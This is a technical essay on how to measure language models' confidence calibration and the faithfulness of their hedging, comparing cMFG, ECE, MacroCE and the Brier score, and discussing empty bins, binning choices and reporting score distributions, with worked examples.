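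None of the papers' definitions of cMFG includes a rule for empty bins. The 2026 paper on uncertainty markers reports that confidences on each task generally spanned the range from 0 to 1, but bins can still be empty when they do. For example, a set with one answer at 0 and 999 at 1 leaves eight of ten bins empty.

Some scores in *MetaFaith* show that empty bins occur. With a prompt that did not mention uncertainty, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of whether models can detect made-up information. A one-statement answer with C = 0.5 cannot score below 0.5, because no value of D is more than 0.5 away. A cMFG of 0.00 is therefore possible for such answers only if the middle bins were empty. By the same reasoning, ten filled bins of one-statement answers cannot average less than 0.20, even with the worst possible wording.

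This affects Liu and colleagues' finding that SAR, a method that estimates confidence by concentrating on the most relevant words and sentences, drastically reduced faithfulness. On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini's cMFG fell from 0.57 to 0.13, and three other models ended up at 0.10 or 0.11. PopQA answers usually consist of one statement (at least 98% of the short answers that Eikema and colleagues generated did), so scores this low almost certainly involve empty bins. SAR may well have reduced faithfulness, but if the 0.57 came from a full set of bins, it isn't comparable with an average that covers only part of the scale or counts empty bins as zero.

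It is harder to tell which rule Liu and colleagues applied. One clue is that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.26 on SciQ, a set of school science questions, again with a prompt that didn't mention uncertainty. Suppose Gemini stated everything as fact, as models often did with such prompts, and was confident enough that only the top three of ten bins had answers, with mean scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Leaving out the seven empty bins would give an overall score of 0.85, counting them as 0.5 would give about 0.61, and counting them as 0 would give 0.255, which is close to the published score.

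Scoring empty bins as 0 would also lower cMFG on easy datasets, where a model is rarely unsure. In *MetaFaith*, cMFG and accuracy were negatively correlated across datasets for 11 of the 16 models, though only weakly for several. However, Gemini's SciQ score rose to 0.70 with the best prompt. If empty bins scored 0, that would require at least seven filled bins, so the prompt would have had to spread out the model's confidences as well as change its wording. That is possible but not obviously likely, and low decisiveness ratings for very short answers could explain the 0.26 instead.

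Liu and colleagues take scores below 0.5 to mean that a model is less faithful than one whose decisiveness is random. If empty bins counted as 0, some of those scores may be low only because the model was confident.

Nearly empty bins also cause problems, whichever rule we use for empty ones. Suppose Model D gave one more answer, with confidence 0.1, and stated it as plain fact. If we leave out empty bins, that single answer in 1,001 would lower the model's cMFG from 1.00 to (0.1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.70.

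## Calibration against correctness: ECE, Brier score and MacroCE

Researchers were debating how to weight factual calibration scores two years before Yona and colleagues proposed cMFG. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), weights each confidence level by how often the model uses it, so it can hide large errors at rarely used levels. MacroCE, proposed in 2022, gives the group of right answers and the group of wrong answers equal weight. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is older than both and avoids some of their faults.

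### How ECE weights its bins

To compute ECE, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, usually 10 or 15 bins of equal width. In each bin, they take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, and weight it by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = (n₁/N) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/N) × |acc_M − conf_M|

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of bins and nₖ is the number of answers in bin k. A lower score is better, and 0 means accuracy and mean confidence match in every bin. The confidence can be a number the model states or an estimate of its intrinsic confidence.

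Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers. It has confidence 0.95 in 1,900 of them, and 1,805 of those (95%) are right. It has confidence 0.55 in the other 100, and only 15 are right. The gap is 0 in the first bin and 0.40 in the second, so

ECE = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

Although the ECE is only 0.02, one of the two bins is badly calibrated. Its answers have a confidence of 0.55, but only 15% of them are correct. The unweighted average of the calibration gaps in the two bins is 0.20, ten times the ECE.

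ECE also depends on how often the model reports each confidence level. If the same model gave 1,000 answers at each level, and its accuracy at each level did not change, its ECE would rise from 0.02 to 0.20.

The unweighted average is the counterpart of cMFG, but it works less well for factual calibration because a single answer is either right or wrong. If the model gave just one answer with confidence 0.55, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin would be 0.45 or 0.55 however well calibrated the model was, so the average over the two bins would be at least 0.225.

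Maximum calibration error is the gap in the worst bin, so a bin with very few answers can determine it. In the example, it is 0.40. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses it alongside ECE in a test where models fill gaps in proofs. Claude 4.5 Opus had an error of 0.05 at the highest confidence level but 0.22 in its worst bin.

### The case against ECE

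Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, as long as that confidence equals its overall accuracy. The model in the example is right on 1,820 of 2,000 questions, so a constant confidence of 0.91 would give an ECE of zero without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. On easy questions the constant doesn't need to be chosen carefully, because uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026).

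Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, based their case against ECE on this weakness. They studied older question-answering systems that retrieve Wikipedia passages and extract a span of text as the answer. The standard remedy for overconfidence in such systems is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This changes the confidences but not the answers. On Natural Questions, it reduced ECE from 0.271 to 0.040. On HotpotQA, however, it moved every confidence to between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together. Using accuracy on a separate development set as the confidence for every answer reduced ECE on Natural Questions even further, to 0.02 or less.

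They also resampled the data to vary the share of right answers. Before temperature scaling, ECE for the same system was 0.700 at 10% accuracy, 0.342 at 50% and 0.080 at 90%. The published figures for 10% accuracy imply a mean confidence of about 0.90 on right answers and 0.79 on wrong ones. If those means stayed the same at 50% accuracy, overall mean confidence would be 0.845, and a model that is overconfident in every bin would have an ECE of 0.845 − 0.5 = 0.345. This is very close to the published 0.342, so the change in accuracy can explain the fall in ECE without any change in how the system assigns confidence.

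Removing the bins doesn't solve this problem. Si and colleagues first tried the average absolute difference between each confidence c and the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This instance-level error also fell steeply as accuracy rose, from 0.719 to 0.081. They therefore averaged it separately over right and wrong answers and gave the two means equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × ( mean of 1 − c over right answers + mean of c over wrong answers )

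MacroCE stayed between 0.44 and 0.45 at the three accuracy levels. Temperature scaling lowered it only slightly on Natural Questions, from 0.436 to 0.425, and the constant-confidence method scored 0.50.

In the example with 2,000 answers, mean confidence is 0.947 on right answers and 0.761 on wrong ones. MacroCE is therefore ½ × (0.053 + 0.761) = 0.407. Most of this comes from the 95 wrong answers with confidence 0.95, which add nothing to ECE because 5% of answers at that confidence should be wrong.

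### What MacroCE rewards

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to interpret:

MacroCE = ½ × [ 1 − ( mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong ) ]

So MacroCE depends only on the difference between the mean confidence on right answers and the mean confidence on wrong ones. Any constant confidence scores 0.5, since the two means are then equal. Resampling the evaluation set hardly affects MacroCE, because it changes the number of right answers but not the typical confidence of right or wrong ones. In effect, MacroCE standardises every evaluation set to half right and half wrong answers, much as cMFG standardises to a uniform mix of confidences.

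Despite its name, MacroCE is not really a measure of calibration. A model with mean confidence 0.95 when right and 0.75 when wrong scores 0.40, and so does one with means of 0.25 and 0.05. If both models are right 90% of the time, the second is severely underconfident, but its MacroCE is the same as the first's.

MacroCE also rewards exaggeration. Its error is linear in confidence, so if raising the confidence of an answer slightly is expected to help, raising it all the way to 1 helps most. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, on a set with n_R right answers and n_W wrong ones. Raising its confidence lowers the expected error when

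p / n_R > (1 − p) / n_W

which is the same as saying that p is above the model's overall accuracy. The best confidence is then 1 for every answer more likely to be right than average, and 0 for every answer less likely. In the example, overall accuracy is 0.91. An answer with a 90% chance of being right would therefore do best with a confidence of 0, which no reader would want to see.

The table compares four ways of assigning confidence to the same 2,000 answers. The last column is the Brier score, explained below.

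| Confidence in the 1,900 and the 100 | ECE | MacroCE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.55 (original) | 0.020 | 0.407 | 0.0595 |
| 0.91 for all (overall accuracy) | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.0819 |
| 0.95 and 0.15 (accuracy of each group) | 0.000 | 0.314 | 0.0515 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.055 | 0.268 | 0.0550 |

The second and third rows both have a perfect ECE, although only the third shows which answers to doubt. MacroCE ranks the last row best, where 1,900 answers are given with 100% confidence and 95 of them are wrong. Only the Brier score ranks the third row best.

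Si and colleagues chose absolute errors because, they argue, squared errors favour middling confidences, which are less useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. They also ran a small study in which 20 people, five in each of four conditions, judged whether 100 answers were correct. Participants who saw temperature-scaled confidences had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.54. Those who saw confidences from the researchers' own method, which assigns only 0 or 1, scored 0.58. This method also did better than temperature scaling on MacroCE but worse on ECE.

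This is some evidence for MacroCE, but the groups were small and the task favoured it. Participants had to judge each answer right or wrong, and a confidence of 0 or 1 is already such a judgement. Someone weighing a 10% risk against a 30% risk needs values between 0 and 1, and the researchers acknowledge that some applications call for moderate confidence.

In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) treat calibration as a property of a population that lets a decision-maker predict the average loss. They reject the idea that it should separate individual right answers from wrong ones. They found that their measure, the extra loss from acting on uncalibrated probabilities, predicted the gains from recalibration well, while ECE was mostly uncorrelated with those gains.

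The choice of summary has changed conclusions about prompting, too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 break questions into smaller ones and answer them together. Compared with an ordinary prompt, ECE improved from 0.303 to 0.260 while MacroCE worsened from 0.546 to 0.660. (Elsewhere they report a MacroCE above 1, which the formula with the ½ doesn't allow, so their values may not be comparable with those from 2022.)

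### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected squared error is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the confidence, and the second is zero only when c = p, so the best strategy is to give the true probability. If p = 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, and a confidence of 1 has 0.30. The expected absolute errors are 0.42 and 0.30, so the order reverses. Statisticians call a score "strictly proper" if, like the Brier score, it makes the true probability the unique best answer.

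In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the squared gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of answers. It closely resembles ECE, and lower is better.
- Resolution is the squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, with the same weights. It is high when the bins separate likely answers from unlikely ones.
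- Uncertainty is overall accuracy times one minus overall accuracy. It depends on how many answers are right and not on the confidences.

The split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. In the example, reliability is 0.05 × 0.40² = 0.008, resolution is 0.0304 and uncertainty is 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0819, so the Brier score is 0.008 − 0.0304 + 0.0819 = 0.0595. A constant confidence of 0.91 has perfect reliability but no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.0819.

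In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found much the same contrast in real data. They compared three kinds of recalibrated confidence on the same 842 answers from small Qwen2.5 models. Of these answers, 28% were right.

| Source of confidence | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
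| Stated by the model | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Estimated from hidden states | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had about half the ECE of sampling agreement, but also half the resolution, and its Brier score was worse. It clustered near the overall accuracy and, in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, never went above 0.50. Anyone choosing between the three measures on ECE alone would have picked stated confidence, which was the least able to separate right answers from wrong ones.

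The Brier score weights every answer equally, so rare confidence levels have little effect on it. In the example, lowering the confidence of the 100 badly calibrated answers from 0.55 to 0.15 reduces the score by only 0.008.

The other limitation is the uncertainty term, which makes scores hard to compare between datasets. In *TRACE*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 ways of estimating confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model got only 86 of 817 questions right, so assigning that rate as the confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.0942. All 21 methods scored between 0.091 and 0.094, so most barely improved on this constant guess, even though their scores were far better than the 0.16 to 0.22 they got on TriviaQA. Reporting the fraction of the uncertainty that the confidences remove corrects for this. The best method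 removed about 3% on TruthfulQA (1 − 0.091/0.0942), compared with 27% in the example above.

### Bins, chance and sample size

ECE depends on the bins as well as the model. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the answers in the top bin have confidence 0.92 and are all correct, and the other half have confidence 0.98 and 90% of them are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin's gap is 0. If we split the bin at 0.95, each half has a gap of 0.08. Splitting a bin never lowers ECE on a given set of answers, so going from 10 equal-width bins to 20 leaves it the same or raises it.

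But some of that increase may be chance. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin of n answers will differ a little from its confidence p. ECE counts every such difference as error, whichever direction it goes in, so it is too high on average in small samples. The expected gap from chance alone is roughly

√( 2p(1 − p) / (πn) )

For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly over ten bins, this gives an expected ECE of about 0.10 with 100 answers, 0.045 with 500 and 0.022 with 2,000. If the 2,000 answers were instead concentrated as in the example, with 1,900 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.55, the expected ECE would be only about 0.006. The bias therefore also depends on the confidence distribution and penalises models that use more of the scale.

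A simulation can show how much of a measured ECE is due to chance. Each run keeps the model's confidences, marks each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE. If the measured ECE is no higher than the values from many such runs, it gives no evidence of miscalibration. The Brier score doesn't have ECE's upward bias because it needs no bins, although its reliability and resolution terms are both slightly too high when computed from bins.

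Equal-mass bins avoid the problem of nearly empty bins. They also turn cMFG into a plain mean. They don't do this for ECE, which takes the absolute value only after averaging within each bin, although with one answer per bin ECE becomes the instance-level error. Si and colleagues compared ECE with equal-mass and equal-width bins in 16 cases, and the two values never differed by more than 0.005. In the eight cases without temperature scaling, they were identical. One would expect this from a very overconfident model, because if confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy regardless of the binning. The result may not hold for models that are overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

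Smoothed estimators do not use bins, so a tiny change in confidence cannot move an answer from one bin to another. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.80, for example, they average the outcomes of all answers, giving most weight to those with confidence close to 0.80. They then average the gaps between estimated accuracy and confidence over the answers. The researcher still has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, which has much the same effect as choosing a bin width. Too much smoothing hides calibration errors, and too little leaves in gaps caused by chance.

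### How stated confidences cluster

Binning works best when confidences are spread over the scale, but language models' stated confidences usually cluster. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that they were mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly multiples of five. Newer models show a similar pattern in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), with an average stated confidence of 88% and a tendency to round to the nearest 5%. Reasoning models rounded less, but 61.1% of their values were still multiples of five.

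Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three datasets. Each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini answered 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. That one value contributes about 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.144 to its ECE, which was 0.15 in total. For Gemini, then, ECE mostly describes what happens when the model says 100. (The accuracies they report on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, are surprisingly low for models this recent, so the exact gaps may not generalise.)

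Clustering also makes the choice of bins matter more. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with 20 and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins. Another of their tables gives 0.07 for the same model and dataset. With 20 equal-width bins, every edge is a multiple of five, so the values the model gives most often fall on the edges. With ten equal-mass bins, at least three contain only 95s, because GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 40.8% of the questions, and those answers are divided among bins arbitrarily.

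Binning choices can create an apparent improvement in ECE. When the researchers asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal-mass bins. Similarly, Llama 4 Maverick's ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal-width bins and from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal-mass bins. The shorter scale did slightly improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but most of the fall in equal-width ECE seems to come from the bins. When a model uses only about 20 values, giving each value its own bin is simpler, though estimates for rare values will still be noisy.

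Models may give too few low-confidence responses to measure calibration well in that range. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models, and each model gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses. Even if those confidences were off by 0.4 on average, they would add less than 0.02 to ECE.

Training on a proper score doesn't necessarily fix the clustering. Wang and colleagues trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its confidence became no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They explain that in reinforcement learning the model learns only from the confidence values it produces, so values it almost never produces receive almost no reinforcement. The trained model mostly moved its answers between a few high confidence values. On a harder set of maths problems, its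 accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Fine-tuning the models first on examples with a wide range of confidences improved both calibration and ranking.

### Calibration within groups of questions

Even a model with the right accuracy at every confidence level can mislead people who ask only certain kinds of question. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four answers, all with confidence 0.8. Two answer questions from one group, and their chances of being right are 0.6 and 0.7. The other two answer questions from a second group, and their chances are 0.9 and 1.0. The average over all four is 0.8, so the model is calibrated overall. But the average is 0.65 in the first group and 0.95 in the second, so the model is overconfident for people who ask the first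 kind of question and underconfident for people who ask the second.

A model is QA-calibrated if, within every group, a fraction p of the answers with confidence p are correct. The corresponding error is calculated like ECE, but compares accuracy with confidence separately for each group. In one example, this error is 0.15 even though ECE is 0.

Manggala and colleagues choose the groups automatically. They convert each question-and-answer pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then repeatedly divide the collection so that similar pairs end up together. They recalibrate confidence within each group and report that this improved QA-calibration by around 10–40% compared with other methods.

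Finer groups describe a particular user's experience better but leave fewer answers in each bin. Dividing 2,000 answers evenly into 16 groups of ten bins each would leave 12 or 13 answers per bin. A perfectly calibrated model would then have an expected error of about 0.09 from chance alone, up from 0.022 without groups. The error also still weights each group by its share of the answers, so a group with 5% of the answers and a gap of 0.4 would add only 0.02. A hospital that cares about a small set of questions on drug doses would need to look at that group's error separately, with enough answers to tell a real gap from chance.

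## Reporting distributions instead of one figure

Suppose two more models each give 1,000 answers and have a mean F of 0.80. Model G has a gap of 0.2 between decisiveness and confidence on every answer. Model H has no gap on 800 answers and the largest possible gap, 1.0, on the other 200. In each of those 200, it states as fact something that all its further answers contradict.

Users of Model G always get a slightly wrong idea of how sure the model is. Users of Model H usually get exactly the right idea, but one answer in five gives them the opposite idea. A developer could fix Model G by slightly shifting all its wording, but to fix Model H they would have to find out what the 200 misleading answers have in common.

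Giving every confidence level equal weight doesn't expose the problem. Model H's 200 bad answers all have C = 0. If they are the only answers in the lowest of ten bins and the other 800 fill the remaining nine, Model H has a cMFG of 0.90. Model G, with answers in all ten bins, still has 0.80. Squaring the gaps before averaging separates the two models (0.04 for G and 0.20 for H), but G then ties with a model that has a gap of 1.0 on 4% of its answers and none on the rest. Any single average will have ties like these, which is the best argument for publishing the distribution of scores.

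### Reliability diagrams and scores by band

For factual calibration, a reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The version for faithfulness plots the mean decisiveness of the answers in each confidence band, with a diagonal line where decisiveness equals confidence. The wording is too certain at points above the diagonal and too hesitant at points below it.

Models A and B from the earlier table have the same diagram, a flat line at D = 1. Model C's line rises from 0.55 to 0.95 and stays above the diagonal. Model D has two points on the diagonal, and Model E has two points at D = 1. Neither has any points below C = 0.7, and the diagram leaves that range blank, so nobody has to choose a score for the empty bins. Gani and colleagues place a chart of the share of traces in each band next to their diagram. Such a chart would show how A and B differ.

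A reliability diagram can also hide mismatches, because it averages D within each band, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. The 75-step trace in the first section would sit almost on the diagonal even though its F(T) is 0.800. Plotting the mean F in each band alongside the diagram reveals the mismatches.

In their 2026 work on metacognitive feedback, Liu and colleagues draw both plots for PopQA, using bands 0.1 wide. They compare the original models with models trained in two ways. The first is the fine-tuning method of Eikema and colleagues, which inserts hedges into training answers. The second is Liu and colleagues' own reinforcement learning method, which rewards a model for reporting confidence close to its intrinsic confidence and gives extra weight to faithful answers when the model also judged its own faithfulness well. The reinforcement learning method worked about equally well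 at every level of confidence, whereas the original and fine-tuned models performed poorly when confidence was low.

With fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's cMFG* on PopQA rose from 0.60 to 0.69 and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.53 to 0.57. These overall scores don't show whether the improvement was small at every level of confidence or larger at a few.

The original models state nearly everything as fact, so they must score lowest at low confidence. The failure there is more informative for the fine-tuned models, which do hedge. Eikema and colleagues found the largest losses from their training among high-confidence answers, but this is compatible with the diagrams, because a band's score can fall and still be higher than the others. Both training methods used PopQA questions, so the diagrams show how the trained models perform on a familiar kind of question.

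### Quantiles, the worst band and large mismatches

Quantiles describe the distribution of F without confidence bands. The lower quartile, for example, is the score that three quarters of answers reach or exceed. It is 0.80 for Model G but 1.00 for Model H, because only a fifth of H's answers are bad. The tenth percentile would reveal those bad answers, since it is 0 for Model H. A researcher who publishes only one quantile can therefore miss a serious failure just below it.

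For each of the five original models, the table gives the lower quartile, the mean F in the worst band, and the share of answers whose gap exceeds each of two cut-offs.

| | Lower quartile of F | Worst band | Gap above 0.4 | Gap above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 10% | 5% |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 75% | 55% |
| Model C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 30% | 0% |
| Model D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
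| Model E | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |

Model A has fewer gaps above 0.4 than Model C but more above 0.6, so someone who set the cut-off after seeing the results could decide which model ranked better.

Like the plain mean, quantiles and shares of large gaps depend on the mix of confidences. Models A and B word their answers identically, yet 10% of A's gaps and 75% of B's are above 0.4. The worst band is the same for both, but even this measure makes Model E look better than it should, because E's confidence is never low. A distribution of F therefore solves the problem that led Yona and colleagues to propose cMFG only if it is broken down by confidence.

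Errors in the confidence estimate can also create large gaps. Suppose a model's further answers agree with its original answer half the time in the long run, and it words that answer so that D = 0.5. If researchers estimate C from ten further answers, chance will produce a gap of 0.3 or more in 11% of cases, compared with 1.2% if they use 20. Two papers that use different numbers of samples could therefore report quite different shares of large mismatches for the same model.

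Gani and colleagues sort their examples into categories by the size of the gap, separately for each confidence estimator. They call the quarter with the smallest gaps aligned, the quarter with the largest gaps strong mismatches, and the half in between moderate mismatches. The mix of categories varied substantially between datasets. They also plotted the share of strong mismatches against cMFG* for each combination of dataset, prompt and estimator, and found that cMFG* was generally lower where the share was higher. They take this as confirmation that the categories capture real variation in faithfulness. The confirmation is fairly weak, because both quantities are computed from the same gaps and some relationship between them is expected. The result does suggest that pairs like Models G and H, with equal averages and very different tails, are not typical of their data.

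The distribution of gaps also differs by estimator. Gaps cluster most tightly when confidence is estimated from token probabilities. Estimates from hidden states and from resampling give more very large gaps.

### The direction of the gap

F does not measure the direction of the gap. The signed gap, D − C, is positive when a model over-claims and negative when it over-hedges.

In the experiments with short answers, models mostly over-claimed because they seldom hedged unless prompted to. Gani and colleagues found a different pattern in reasoning traces and concluded that models often understate their confidence. When they estimated confidence from token probabilities, it exceeded decisiveness in 54.1% of their pooled examples and fell below it in 31.2%. With the hidden-state estimate, confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65.4% of examples, while resampling gave the nearly even split described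 earlier.

These pooled percentages don't show how the models differ. Averaged over the five datasets, QwQ-32B's mean decisiveness is 0.185 below its mean confidence as estimated from hidden states, but DeepSeek-R1-8B's is only 0.013 below. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-8B over-claims on average, with a mean signed gap of +0.071, while QwQ-32B over-hedges, with a mean signed gap of −0.132. Their cMFG* scores on AIME, 0.788 and 0.777, don't reflect this difference.

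The percentages also leave out the size of the gaps. If a model over-hedged by 0.05 on 65% of its answers and over-claimed by 0.6 on 27%, its average signed gap would be +0.13, which indicates over-claiming even though the model over-hedged more often.

Some of the apparent over-hedging may come from the judge that rates decisiveness. Reasoning models often write questions as they work, and the judge's prompt includes an example in which two questions receive a rating of 0.011. A step such as "Is 91 divisible by 7?" doesn't necessarily express doubt, but the judge would probably rate it as very hesitant.

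Over-hedging in this sense can still help the reader. In one of Gani and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1-8B had to work out where a character would look for a camera lens. Its 11 steps had a mean decisiveness of 0.427, a mean confidence of 0.927 (from resampling) and an F(T) of 0.500. The average gap of 0.500 equals the difference between the means, so every mismatch was over-hedging. But the answer was wrong, so a reader who took the hesitant wording seriously would have been better off than one who read a perfectly faithful trace.

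### Similar totals from different behaviour

DeepSeek-R1-8B was distilled from the full DeepSeek-R1, which means the smaller model was trained on reasoning traces produced by the 671-billion-parameter one. Gani and colleagues report a cMFG* of 0.769 for the full model and 0.766 for the distilled one on SuperGPQA, with confidence taken from token probabilities.

The two models' total scores on SuperGPQA were close, but the full model was less decisive and less confident than the distilled one, despite doing better on the questions. The distilled model had a mean decisiveness of 0.741 and a mean confidence of 0.843. On HLE, the models' behaviour differed in the same way, but their totals were further apart, at 0.736 for the full model and 0.785 for the distilled one. Gani and colleagues advise against using a distilled model to judge its teacher's faithfulness, and the SuperGPQA result shows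 that this advice applies even when the totals are close.

A total can also mislead readers about why a score improved. The distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, scored 0.785 on HLE and 0.793 on LegalBench, against 0.546 and 0.586 for Qwen3-8B, which shares its base model. As noted earlier, the distilled model is less confident than Qwen3-8B and sounds more certain. Both differences narrow the gap between wording and confidence, because Qwen3-8B's wording was much more hesitant than its confidence warranted. From the totals alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the distilled model had learned to add hedges where it was unsure. The averages don't show whether its remaining hedges are in the right places, which depends on whether D and C rise and fall together.

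### Change along a trace

Averaging over a trace discards the order of its steps. If a ten-step trace has a gap of 0.4 in each of the first five steps and none in the last five, F(T) is 0.80. F(T) is the same if the gaps are in the last five steps instead, though gaps there would matter more to someone who reads only the end.

Gani and colleagues measured how faithfulness changed from the start of a trace to its end, averaging over datasets and prompts. DeepSeek-R1-8B tended to become slightly less faithful, whereas QwQ-32B consistently became more faithful, so later steps are not generally more faithful. By contrast, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that factual calibration improves as a reasoning model's chain of thought unfolds. The two results are compatible because a model's confidence can become better calibrated while its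 wording reflects that confidence less faithfully.

Differences in trace length may explain part of the contrast between the two models. On AIME, HLE and SuperGPQA, many of DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces ran close to the maximum allowed length, while QwQ-32B's lengths varied more. If the limit cut some traces short, their last step was not a conclusion. However, plots of faithfulness against length showed no simple relationship. The method of estimating confidence can also blur a trend, because the hidden-state estimate keeps 60% of the previous step's value. A sudden loss of confidence therefore appears only gradually, even if the wording changes at once.

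Measuring faithfulness at each step of a reasoning trace can also show whether a change in the total score comes from one stage. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained further on long reasoning traces, its cMFG* on SuperGPQA fell from 0.821 to 0.529, with confidence estimated from hidden states. Mean decisiveness fell from 0.804 to 0.463 while mean confidence rose slightly, so nearly all of the new mismatch was over-hedging. When step-level faithfulness is based on token probabilities, the retrained model scores well below the original along the trace, so the loss is not limited to the opening steps.

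### Objections to profiles

Profiles are awkward for anyone who has to choose a model or compile a leaderboard. A researcher could also draw attention to the favourable band scores, since two models, five datasets, three estimators and ten bands would give 300 to choose from.

Profiles are sometimes enough to rank two models, as with Models A and C. When two profiles cross, as they do for wording that hedges too little and wording that hedges too much by the same amount, we can rank them with a single figure only by fixing the mix of confidence levels in advance. This is a good reason to publish the profile, but the single figure is still worth reporting, because choosing it beforehand makes it harder to select favourable results.

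A band's average is noisy when the band contains few answers. Suppose F truly averages 0.80 in all ten bands, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten averages would typically be about 0.73 with 20 answers per band and about 0.78 with 200. Publishing the number of answers and a margin of error for each band shows readers how noisy its average is, and merging neighbouring bands reduces the noise. Leaving out the profile does not reduce it, because cMFG still gives a band with 20 answers a tenth of the total weight.

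Categories based on quartiles are harder to defend. Under Gani and colleagues' definition, strong mismatches make up 25% of examples for every estimator, even those with many more large gaps. The overall share therefore can't be used to compare how faithful the wording is under different estimators, or to measure progress. If every gap halved, a quarter of the examples would still count as strong mismatches once the quartiles were recalculated.

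The categories do allow comparisons between datasets under one estimator. Gani and colleagues group wrong answers in a similar way, counting the top quarter of confidences as very high. A large share of the wrong answers on AIME fell into that group when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, and the share was notably large on LegalBench under resampling. A fixed cut-off, such as a gap of 0.3, would be better for comparing estimators, although it assumes that a confidence of 0.8 means the same thing under each.

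## What a model can score without tracking its confidence

Averaging within confidence bands removes the effect of how often a model is unsure, but the resulting score only partly measures whether the model's wording follows its confidence. A model that attaches the same hedge to every answer can still have a cMFG as high as 0.75, even though the hedge doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt.

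Yona and colleagues agree that such hedging is useless, and write in their 2026 paper that a model which hedges uniformly "provides no signal". An uninformative strategy is a way of wording answers whose decisiveness doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The scores of these strategies can be calculated from the definition of cMFG.

### The score of a fixed hedge

Suppose a model words every answer with the same decisiveness, d. For cMFG, we treat its confidence as evenly spread between 0 and 1. The confidence is below d with probability d, and the gap is then d/2 on average. It is above d with probability 1 − d, and the gap is then (1 − d)/2 on average. The average gap is therefore

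d²/2 + (1 − d)²/2 = ½ − d + d²

and the score is

cMFG = ½ + d − d²

This is 0.50 when d = 1, 0.66 when d = 0.8, and reaches its maximum of 0.75 when d = 0.5. One prompt that Gani and colleagues tested lists hedges with a confidence level for each. The table gives the cMFG of a model that used the same hedge from this list in every answer, assuming the judge rated it at the listed level.

| Wording of every answer | D | cMFG |
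|---|---|---|
| plain fact | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| "highly likely" | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| "probably" | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| "about even" | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| "unlikely" | 0.21 | 0.67 |

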